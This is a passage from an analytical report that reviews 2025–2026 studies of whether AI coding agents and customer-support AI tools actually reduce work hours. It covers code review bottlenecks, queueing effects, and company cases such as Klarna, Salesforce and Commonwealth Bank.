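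Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed tenfold gains or more on at least two questions. Two had public work METR could examine, and METR is confident that both were exaggerating. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

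Analysing records of people's work with AI doesn't fully solve this problem. In another analysis, METR (2026) had a language model read coding transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The transcripts leave out everything people did without AI, so the estimated savings are probably higher than the savings across a whole job. The estimates are also for a generic experienced engineer, who would usually be slower than a specialist doing familiar work.

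### More merged code at Microsoft

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who work at Microsoft, compared what the company's programmers produced before and after getting Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI. Developers run these agents from a text terminal, and the agents can edit files and run commands themselves. Microsoft's engineers already had other versions of Copilot, so the study measures what the agents added to existing AI tools.

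The researchers compared the output of engineers who used one of the agents in the week of January 5, 2026, with a forecast of their output without the agents. They built the forecast from the daily output of colleagues who never used the agents, after fitting it to 461 days of earlier data. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than forecast, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the difference is within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that the gain faded.

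Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the forecast missed. To check for this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis as though the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval that includes zero. This makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead, but it doesn't rule out a change that affected them in January, such as a deadline on a product many of them worked on.

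Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In weeks when engineers used an agent on at least five days, they merged 50% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use one. In weeks with three days of use, they merged 15% more. Engineers may use agents most in weeks when they have a lot of easy coding to do, so using agents more might not increase their output. The gain was 24.9% for engineers who used only Copilot CLI and 11.4% for those who used only Claude Code. The researchers can't explain this difference, and they disclose that Microsoft owns the company that makes Copilot.

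The biggest limitation is that the study counted pull requests and didn't measure how long anyone worked, so some of the extra output could come from longer days. The count can also miss added complexity that someone has to deal with later. In a survey of Microsoft employees who had attended an event on agents, some said they now took on changes they would never have attempted before. One senior engineer said that a coding assignment often took five to ten prompts to clarify and several more to fix errors, with a wait of 10 to 15 minutes each time. The engineer still found this useful because they could review designs or attend meetings while they waited. An assignment like that could take longer from start to finish but need less of the engineer's attention.

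Other companies report much larger increases. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Their output grew much less than the amount of code because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate.

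*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which covers 718 firms, also finds that coding assistants and agents raise coding productivity. Software output rises by less, partly because of the load on code reviewers.

### What the latest studies imply for current tools

Two studies from November 2026 compare newer models with slightly older ones. They seem to disagree, but they measure different things.

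Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared developers' pull requests with and without access to a stronger model. On June 12, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. When Fable 5 was available, its users merged 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests within a week, but the interval (−1.4 to 4.3) includes zero. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

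That is good evidence that losing Fable 5 didn't stop anyone from working. It's weaker evidence that the better model saved no time, because these developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week and the rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge doesn't show that someone else found the code good enough. Hua also found that developers who switched to newer models during 2026 merged 2.4% more pull requests in the week after switching than developers who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. That range includes a useful gain, and a week gives developers little time to change what they attempt. None of these comparisons measures how many hours the developers worked.

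METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot with a different design. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same AI training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

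A script's running time can keep improving, so it can reflect a better model's benefit even when a count of merged pull requests wouldn't. The gap between the models was also probably wider than in Hua's study, because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6. Finally, the task suits AI unusually well, because an agent can try a change, time the script and find out at once whether it helped, without years of knowledge about a large codebase.

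The design solves much of METR's recruitment problem because nobody has to work without AI, but it can't directly show how much faster people are with AI than without it. If people with Opus 4.6 did at least as well as they would have done alone, which is probably a safe assumption for this task, then people with Fable 5 could match eight hours of unaided work in 4.4 hours or less. A result from one task like this doesn't necessarily apply to maintaining a ten-year-old project.

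Writing the first version of a program faster can also cause problems later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people with coding agents completed an initial task more accurately than people without them. The agent users then scored substantially lower on questions about their own code, and did little better when they had to extend it. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were hard to help partly because they knew their code so well. Programmers who let agents write most of their code may never gain that knowledge, which would make them more dependent on the tools and could make later changes slower.

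The tools that programmers use at the end of 2026 are much more likely to speed them up than to slow them down. The 19% slowdown was measured among experts working on familiar code with models from early 2025, and the same kind of trial had stopped finding a slowdown later that year. The size of the speedup is much less certain. The 24% figure from Microsoft measures output among people who chose to use agents, the threefold gain in METR's survey is self-reported, and the 1.8 times figure in METR's pilot compares two models on one favourable task. None of these three speedup figures measures hours saved, so they are a poor basis for planning staffing.

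## What happens to the rest of a software company when code is written faster?

After a developer writes code, a colleague usually reviews it, automated tests run on it, and the team merges it into the shared code and releases it to users. Then someone has to maintain it for years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing at roughly 25–35% of the whole cycle, so even a tool that made both instant would cut the total by only about that much.

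Even that assumes the other stages take no longer than before. If programmers use the saved time to write more code, reviewers have more to read.

### Why faster coding can lengthen the wait for review

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle ten pull requests a day on average. Pull requests arrive at irregular times, and some take much longer to review than others, so a queue forms even when reviewers have time to spare. In the simplest queueing model, the average time in days from submission to the end of the review is

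> 1 / (pull requests reviewers can handle per day − pull requests submitted per day)

A change takes half a day to get through review when there are eight pull requests a day, and two days when there are 9.5. So 19% more pull requests make each change take four times as long, and at ten a day the queue grows without limit.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates this for different kinds of team. In a team with little spare capacity, AI-generated code fills the review queue until changes take at least five times as long to reach users, but a team with spare reviewers and frequent releases gets its changes out sooner than before. We can't learn from a simulation how many real teams are in each position.

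*Queue & AI* (2026) describes another way queues can grow, even if nobody writes more code. Suppose one person handles tasks that each take an hour by hand. With AI, nine in ten take half an hour, but the tenth takes four hours in all because an error slips past review and the task comes back. The average task time falls from 60 minutes to 51. Yet if eight tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait before work starts on a task rises from 2 hours to about 2.3. Waiting time depends on the average of the squared task times, so a few very long tasks can increase it substantially.

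Longer queues increase workload only if people spend more hours reviewing and repairing code, or lose time switching between half-finished changes. A pull request that sits untouched for two days delays the product but takes up nobody's time.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what happens inside one company when code is written faster. The company is a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

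In early 2025, active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who submitted none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

It's harder to say how much of this came from AI. To estimate it, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing developers who started using AI with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then rose further as the developer used it more. Their main estimate is that the two effects together multiply output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

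Most of that 1.46 comes from an association between output and accumulated use. Developers who submit a lot of code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output may partly explain heavy use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users' output did not increase.

He and colleagues also estimated a simpler quantity, the average change after adoption, without a separate term for accumulated use. This estimate depends heavily on the method:

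| Method | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 1.42 times |
| Also adjusting for anything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.22 times |
| Comparing adopters only with people who had not yet adopted (two versions) | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

The last two estimates aren't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By early 2026, few developers without AI remained to compare with, and their output was rising too. The strictest methods therefore treat much of that year's increase as something that would have happened anyway. This may understate AI's effect, because AI could have helped everyone, for example through automated reviewers. About a third of the comparison developers, who had no recorded AI use, had also submitted at least one pull request with the company's label for AI-written code.

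He et al. estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure relies on the link with accumulated use, so a reader who distrusts that link could reasonably settle on about 1.2.

The gain depended strongly on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12% and not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues conjecture in *Vibe Coding* (2026) that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code, and that this explains much of the disagreement between studies. METR's finding that AI slowed experts working on ten-year-old projects fits this conjecture, though Michels and colleagues point out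 that none of the studies they reviewed set out to test it.

### Who reviewed the extra code

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Active days per developer per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
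| Claude Code spending per developer per month | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. AI review bots covered most of the shortfall. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

The number of pull requests that got a written human comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, even though their share fell to 21%, because the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one. He and colleagues didn't measure the hours spent on review, but these figures suggest that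 total human reviewing time rose, or at least didn't fall.

Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first commit to the end of review. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered, but only because a smaller share of them went through careful review. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size that month. Because the AI-labelled pull requests didn't go through more rounds of revision, the researchers attribute the delay to overloaded reviewers, though they can't rule out that the changes were harder to understand.

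These records contain no evidence that developers worked less. The small rises in active days and off-hours work probably overstate any increase in hours, because every extra pull request leaves another timestamp. Total submissions grew by a factor of 3.1, but submissions per person grew by a factor of only 2.09, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of the new submitters may have been managers, whose output rose by 86% when they adopted AI. The company had asked its engineers for more output.

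The spending figures cover only Claude Code and work out to less than $2 per pull request in July 2025 and about $19 in April 2026. If an engineer costs the company $100 an hour, $856 buys less than nine hours of work, or about 5% of a working month, so even a modest speedup pays for the tool.

Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), a vendor's study of more than 130,000 developers, finds that AI spending by the heaviest users now rivals the cost of hiring someone. Michels and colleagues describe three developers who ran about a hundred coding agents at once to review every change and bug report, at a cost of $1.3 million in 30 days. Automation on that scale might save many hours of work and still cost more than the people it replaces.

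### Is thinner review a saving or a postponed cost?

The company was right to use fewer human reviewers per change if they were finding little of value, but if they were catching problems that now surface later, someone will have to spend the hours saved on review on repairs instead.

He and colleagues found several signs that the extra output was real and that quality held up. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't inflating the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general,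 not just with repairs.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests how well AI reviewers find bugs, points out that human reviewers' comments include nitpicks that the code's authors accept for social reasons. Dropping those comments saves time without making the product worse.

But the quality measures miss a lot. A constant failure rate across 3.1 times as many changes means 3.1 times as many failures. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, more than new features or maintenance work. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they can't say whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* adds that a company's failure rate can fall simply because rework adds more small releases.

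The test of follow-up fixes also can't detect small increases that would matter. Suppose skipping a careful review saves ten minutes, and a bug that slips through takes ten hours to fix. Skipping the review then saves time only if it lets through fewer than 1.7 extra bugs per 100 changes. He and colleagues estimate that fixes rose by 0.3 percentage points more than new features did, but their p-value of 0.78 implies a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 2.4 points, which includes increases large enough to wipe out the saving. The test also compares AI-written changes with other changes, so it doesn't measure what happens when people stop reviewing.

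*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists purposes of code review besides finding bugs, including security, keeping the design consistent and spreading knowledge of the code. It also raises the question of what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. The second model may miss the same problems as the first. The experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* suggests that programmers understand less of the code that agents write for them, so if no colleague reads a change, there may be nobody at the company who understands it.

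He and colleagues cite two studies of what happens to AI-assisted code later, and their results differ. An earlier study by He and other colleagues found that open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor sped up in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which other developers later extended code written with AI help, and found no penalty. Both studies cover AI-assisted code in general, so they don't settle what skipping review does.

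A company could test whether thinner review only postpones work by randomly selecting a few hundred of the changes it now approves automatically and having people review them carefully. It would then record the hours people spend on repairs, outages and later edits for the reviewed changes and for the rest. If the reviews save more hours over the next year or two than they took, thinner review is postponing work. Without random assignment, the comparison would be less informative, because people tend to review the risky changes. The longest follow-up in He and colleagues' data was 14 days, which is far too short to show whether code is hard to maintain.

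### What other companies' data show

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* reports much worse effects on quality. Faros sells software that tracks engineering teams, so it benefits if companies worry about problems they can't see. The report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

In the high-use quarters, developers merged 16% more pull requests and completed 34% more tasks. The median time in review rose more than fivefold, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. Bugs per developer rose by 54%. Incidents, meaning failures in software that customers are using, rose by 243% per pull request.

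Faros had no comparison group, so these changes include the effects of everything else that happened to the teams over the same period. It also reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which tends to leave out cases where little changed.

The incident figures don't fit together either. Faros reports 58% more incidents a month. If incidents per pull request rose by 243%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet developers were merging more of them. The two figures may come from different groups of teams. The bug figures are more consistent, with bugs up 54% per developer and 29% per pull request. That implies about 20% more pull requests per developer, close to the 16% that Faros measured. The rise in bugs is therefore easier to believe than the tripling of incidents per pull request.

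Faros agrees with He and colleagues that output rose and that review became a bottleneck. Their findings on quality conflict less than they first appear to, because He and colleagues had no data on bug reports or incidents. Faros's figures give reason to suspect that some of the time saved on review is later spent on repairs, but they can't show how much.

Reviews sometimes get shorter with AI tools. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which AI tools shortened the review cycle and increased the amount of code shipped by 28%.

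DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals every year. In 2024 it linked AI use to slower software delivery. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links AI use to faster delivery, but still to less stable releases. In the full results, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, people who used AI more also reported better code and more time spent on valuable work, with about the same levels of burnout and friction. It's a little odd for better code to go with less stable releases, unless the releases are larger or more frequent, or people overrate the code.

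DORA concludes that AI amplifies a company's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices offer some protection. Faros disputes this, saying that its strongest teams deteriorated as much as the rest. It argues that surveys capture how developers feel and miss what happens later. That's a fair objection, given how badly the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed. But Faros's data have no comparison group, so they can't rule out that good practices help. Both could be partly right, because in the queueing model spare review capacity protects a team, and a team with excellent practices can still lack it.

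DORA's May 2026 report on the return on AI investment predicts that productivity will dip for one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). He et al. saw no such dip, and output rose in the first month. But they counted pull requests, which would not show time spent learning the tools if people made up for it elsewhere.

In a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to engineering teams, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). The drop may reflect different respondents or better estimates rather than smaller savings. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. If that's accurate, some of the developers' savings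 became work for more senior people.

### One engineer instead of four

In at least one project, the hours seem to have fallen a lot. *One Developer Is All You Need* describes a digital signature service that the Brazilian bank Itaú had planned for four people to build in six three-week stages. One experienced engineer with four AI agents finished it in three stages, reducing the work from a planned 24 person-stages to three, or by 87.5%. Testers found one defect in the finished service, and none turned up after release.

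The comparison is with a plan, and no second team built the same service without AI. The engineer also collected the data for the study. The total leaves out the hours of people outside the team, such as the accessibility specialist who had to approve every feature. Still, the plan would have to be off by a factor of eight to explain the whole gap.

The bank reduced the workload by assigning fewer people, whereas the company in He and colleagues' study asked each of its engineers for more. The bank's remaining engineer did not have to coordinate with three other people, and had worked with the bank's systems for four years and could judge most of the agents' output alone. But each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to finish, even as the engineer sped up, because the approvals and handovers depended on other people.

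## Does AI reduce the work of customer support staff?

Customer support should be one of the easier places for faster work to reduce the hours worked. Companies count every contact and time every chat, and no reviewers or release schedules delay a finished answer. Some AI tools suggest replies to a support worker, who stays in charge of the chat. Others reply to the customer directly and transfer the chat to a person when they can't resolve the problem.

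*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a Fortune 500 company that sells software to small businesses. Mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of these workers a tool built on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. The tool read the chat and suggested replies and links to internal documents, which workers could edit or ignore. The company had few trainers and a limited budget, so people on the same team got the tool at different times, which let the researchers use difference-in-differences.

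Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour than the baseline of about two. Their average chat was 3.7 minutes shorter, down from 43 minutes. Shorter chats explain a little more than half of the gain, and the rest came from handling more chats at once. Multiplying chats per hour by chat length gives an average of about 1.7 open chats before the tool and 1.8 after, so the work became slightly more intense. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

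The tool helped new and less skilled workers most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth and people with more than a year in the job had no significant gain. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. Workers also seem to have learned from the tool, because during outages they were still faster than before they had it, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. The tool therefore helps most where many workers are new, and would save much less at a company whose staff stay for a decade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year.

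The tool may also have saved time for other people at the company. Customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats before the rollout, and that share fell by almost a quarter. New workers with the tool were less likely to quit, which would mean less recruiting and training. However, the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer worker-hours (a 15% productivity gain would imply 13%), but they had no data on whether it did. They note that better support might lead more customers to ask for help, and one manager told them that skilled workers at some contact centres were already reviewing AI suggestions and writing better ones. The study is good evidence that each solved problem took fewer hours, but it doesn't show whether the company's total hours fell.

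### At Alibaba, suggestions saved five seconds per chat

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar assistant on Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. The trial included 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job, who handled refunds, returns and other order problems. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

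Workers with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but this stage lasts only about 36 seconds. Whole chats became 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers returned with the same problem within three days just as often.

The effect was small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using suggestions in every chat would shorten chats by about 4%, at least for workers who take up the tool when offered it. The work also differed from that at the software company, where workers spent most of a 40-minute chat finding out what was wrong. At Taobao, the diagnosis takes seconds, and the worker may then need to contact the seller or get approval for a refund, which the assistant can't speed up.

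Even those five seconds may overstate the work saved, because the length of a chat includes the time the customer spends typing and the time the worker spends on other customers. Workers typically had two or three chats open, and their own typing time did not fall. The trial is better evidence that customers got quicker answers than that the company needed fewer staff hours.

### Shorter chats save work only if customers don't come back

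At Taobao, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. If every chat has the same chance r of leading to another one, the average problem takes

> 1 / (1 − r)

chats, or about 1.6 when r is 38%. The time per problem is the length of a chat multiplied by this number. A tool that makes chats shorter by a share s therefore saves nothing if it also raises the repeat rate by s × (1 − r). A 10% cut in chat length would disappear if the repeat rate rose from 38% to about 44%. A cut of 1.1% would disappear if it rose by just 0.7 percentage points.

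A company that tracks only chat length can't tell whether it is saving work, because a worker can always end a chat sooner by giving a vague answer. A colleague then probably has to deal with the customer's next message. In the Alibaba trial, the 95% interval for the change in repeat contacts runs from about −0.4 to 0.4 points, which is narrow enough to suggest that the small saving was real on average.

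Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure of whether a customer's problem was solved. They miss customers who give up, and they include customers who come back to ask when a refund will arrive, even if the worker did everything right. Ni and colleagues think repeat contacts didn't fall because Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer stayed the same. If the rules don't allow a refund, a faster and friendlier reply won't get the customer one, though the customer may rate the reply more highly.

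### The best-rated workers gave worse service

Ni and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their ratings before the trial. In the bottom fifth, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points and shortened chats by 5.7%. In the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points, with no significant change in chat length. The tool probably created work for these top workers, about 1.5% more chats per problem if their customers normally come back as often as everyone else's.

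The proposed explanation is divided attention. Ni and colleagues estimate that when top workers used the assistant, they spent 27% more time away from each chat and took 9% longer to reply. During half of these absences, they were in the opening stage of another customer's chat, where the assistant offers its suggestions. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by an estimated 3.5 percentage points, while later ones hardly changed. This suggests that customers were more likely to have lost patience and started again than to have received a wrong answer.

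Ni and colleagues found little support for four other explanations: that top workers got worse suggestions, relied on them too much, spent longer deciding whether to use them, or were assigned more chats. But the estimate for time away is only weakly significant, and they describe their evidence as consistent with disrupted work, not as proof of it.

The gaps between the fifths may also be smaller than they look. Some workers in the top fifth had probably been lucky with their earlier ratings, and some in the bottom fifth unlucky, so both groups should have drifted back towards the average even without AI. Comparing them with similar workers who lacked the assistant should remove this drift. Yet the bottom fifth's estimated gain of 0.81 is almost identical to the simple rise in its ratings, 0.80. This would mean that the worst-rated workers without the assistant hardly improved at all, which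 is surprising because their ratings should have drifted up too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slightly worse service among the most skilled workers, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

### When AI runs the chat and a person supervises

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that dealt with customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the trial, which covered 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. In the second half of the month, 302 of the workers supervised the agent as it handled standard problems, and dealt with everything else themselves. The other workers handled all their chats without it.

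Only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the AI agent, and a person often had to take over even those. A monitoring algorithm could trigger the handover when the problem was too hard for the agent or the customer seemed frustrated, and the supervising worker could also step in before the algorithm did.

| What happened in the agent's chats | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating (out of 5) |
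|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| The algorithm escalated a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The algorithm escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The last three columns compare these chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. Wang and colleagues report that chats became 64.6% shorter when the agent finished alone, but that figure is a coefficient on the logarithm of time, equivalent to a 48% fall. The table converts the other lengths in the same way.

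The agent was suited to 5.8% of chats and finished 35% of those, or about 2% of all chats. Across all the chats that suited it, including the escalated ones, average length fell by about 15% and ratings fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 5.2. By the formula above, they would have to rise by almost nine points to cancel out a 15% saving, so some of the saving probably remained. Workers may have saved more time than the fall in chat length, since they didn't have to write the agent's messages, but the trial did not measure how long they spent supervising.

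Handovers of frustrated customers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over wrote fewer messages, asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions than in other escalations. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the customer was already lost. They recommend earlier handovers, which customers would probably support. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), 87% said that companies using generative AI in customer service must offer a way to reach a person.

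But the comparison probably makes late handovers look worse than they are. The researchers matched each escalated chat to a similar human-handled chat on features such as the type of problem and the customer's history. They couldn't know which of the human-handled customers would have become angry with the AI agent, so the escalated chats probably included more people who would have been angry with anyone. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the escalation happened afterward. For the same reason, the chats that the AI agent finished alone were probably easier than their matches.

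The chats that workers handled without the agent also became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. These chats made up 94% of the total, so they probably account for most of the 3% fall in average chat length. Workers had as many chats open as before, but the agent was running some of them, so the workers switched away from the harder chats less often.

At least some of the freed attention therefore went into better service, and pay may have encouraged this. Alibaba paid workers for each chat and added a quality bonus for those they handled themselves. For chats that suited the agent, pay seems to have depended only on their number. This would have given workers a reason to look after their own customers and make little effort to rescue the agent's.

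This trial is more than two years old and is a poor guide to how much support work AI can now do, since today's AI agents can presumably finish far more than 2% of chats. The finding about freed attention may hold up better because it depends on what managers ask of their staff and how they pay them.

### Removing easy cases makes the average case harder

Companies usually give AI the simplest cases first. The hours saved then fall short of the share of cases removed:

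> share of hours saved = share of cases removed × (average time of those cases / average time of all cases)

Suppose a support team gets 1,000 cases a week, of which 600 take five minutes and 400 take 20. That is about 183 hours of work. If an AI system resolves 500 of the short cases, the number of cases left for the team falls by half, but its work falls by only 23%, to about 142 hours. If a manager then halved the staff, the team could do only about 92 of those 142 hours of work, and the queue would grow every week.

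The average case now takes 17 minutes instead of 11, although nobody is working more slowly. Judging the team by average handling time could make its performance look much worse. Workers also no longer get the easy cases that gave them a rest between difficult ones, so the same hours may be more tiring.

The calculation assumes that the AI system resolves its cases completely. At Alibaba, problems the AI agent couldn't solve took 21% longer than similar ones a person handled from the start. If an AI system attempts many cases and hands most of them back, it can add to staff hours even while it resolves some cases on its own.

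Suggested replies may still save staff time on many of the harder cases that remain after a company automates the easy ones. At the software company, they shortened chats about the most common problems by about 10% and those about moderately rare ones by 14%. Workers already knew how to deal with the common problems, so they had less to gain. For the rarest problems, the reduction was 11%, perhaps because the tool had seen too few examples.

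### What happened at companies that cut support jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new AI voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It reversed the decision in August. The Finance Sector Union, which had challenged the cuts, said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong and apologised to the workers.

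The fall in calls that the bank reported was too small on its own to justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week are about 333 hours of work, or roughly nine full-time jobs. Allowing for breaks, training and quiet periods might bring that to 15. Each call would have had to take up 51 minutes of paid time to account for 45 jobs of 38 hours a week. The workers may have had other duties that the bank also expected to disappear.

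This doesn't show that the voice system failed. Calls may have risen for an unrelated reason, and might have risen by another 2,000 a week without the system. To find out, the bank would have had to send a random selection of callers straight to a person and compare the staff hours each group needed, including repeat calls.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to Klarna, this equalled the work of 700 full-time workers, customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

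The comparison of two minutes with 11 probably overstates the gain, because customers with simple problems are more likely to finish with the assistant. Easier cases could also explain part of the fall in repeat inquiries. The figure of 700 jobs implies much less than 11 minutes of work per conversation. At 160 hours a month each, 700 full-time workers would have had just under three minutes of paid time for each of the 2.3 million conversations. That could be enough if workers handle several chats at once or if the conversations were mostly simple.

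In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It added human staff for some customers but kept its AI assistant, and AI continued to handle most chats. That November, Klarna raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of 853 full-time workers. Klarna had bought much of its support from outside contractors, so many of the jobs that disappeared would not have been included in its own headcount.

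The software company Salesforce made a much larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and that AI now handled about half of customer conversations. The company said it had fewer support cases and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. It had also moved hundreds of people into sales, professional services and other teams that work with customers.

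The 44% fall in Salesforce's support staff probably reflects a real drop in the hours that the department needs, because it is too large to be explained by a few badly chosen redundancies, but the size of that drop is harder to estimate. If AI took the easier half of the conversations, staffing should have fallen by well under half. A 44% cut would then mean that the AI system was also taking fairly difficult cases, that the remaining staff were working harder, or that the department had spare capacity to begin with. The people who moved to other teams still work for Salesforce, so the company's total hours fell by less than the department's. Salesforce also has a reason to present the cut as a success, because it sells the AI system that it credits.

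None of these cases has a comparison group, and none of the three companies published its staff's hours before and after. The selection of cases is also a problem, because public reversals and chief executives' boasts make good news stories, while a company that quietly stops replacing people who leave may get no coverage. The cases show that cuts can fail and that large cuts are possible, but we can't tell from news coverage which is more common.

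### How many companies have cut support staff?

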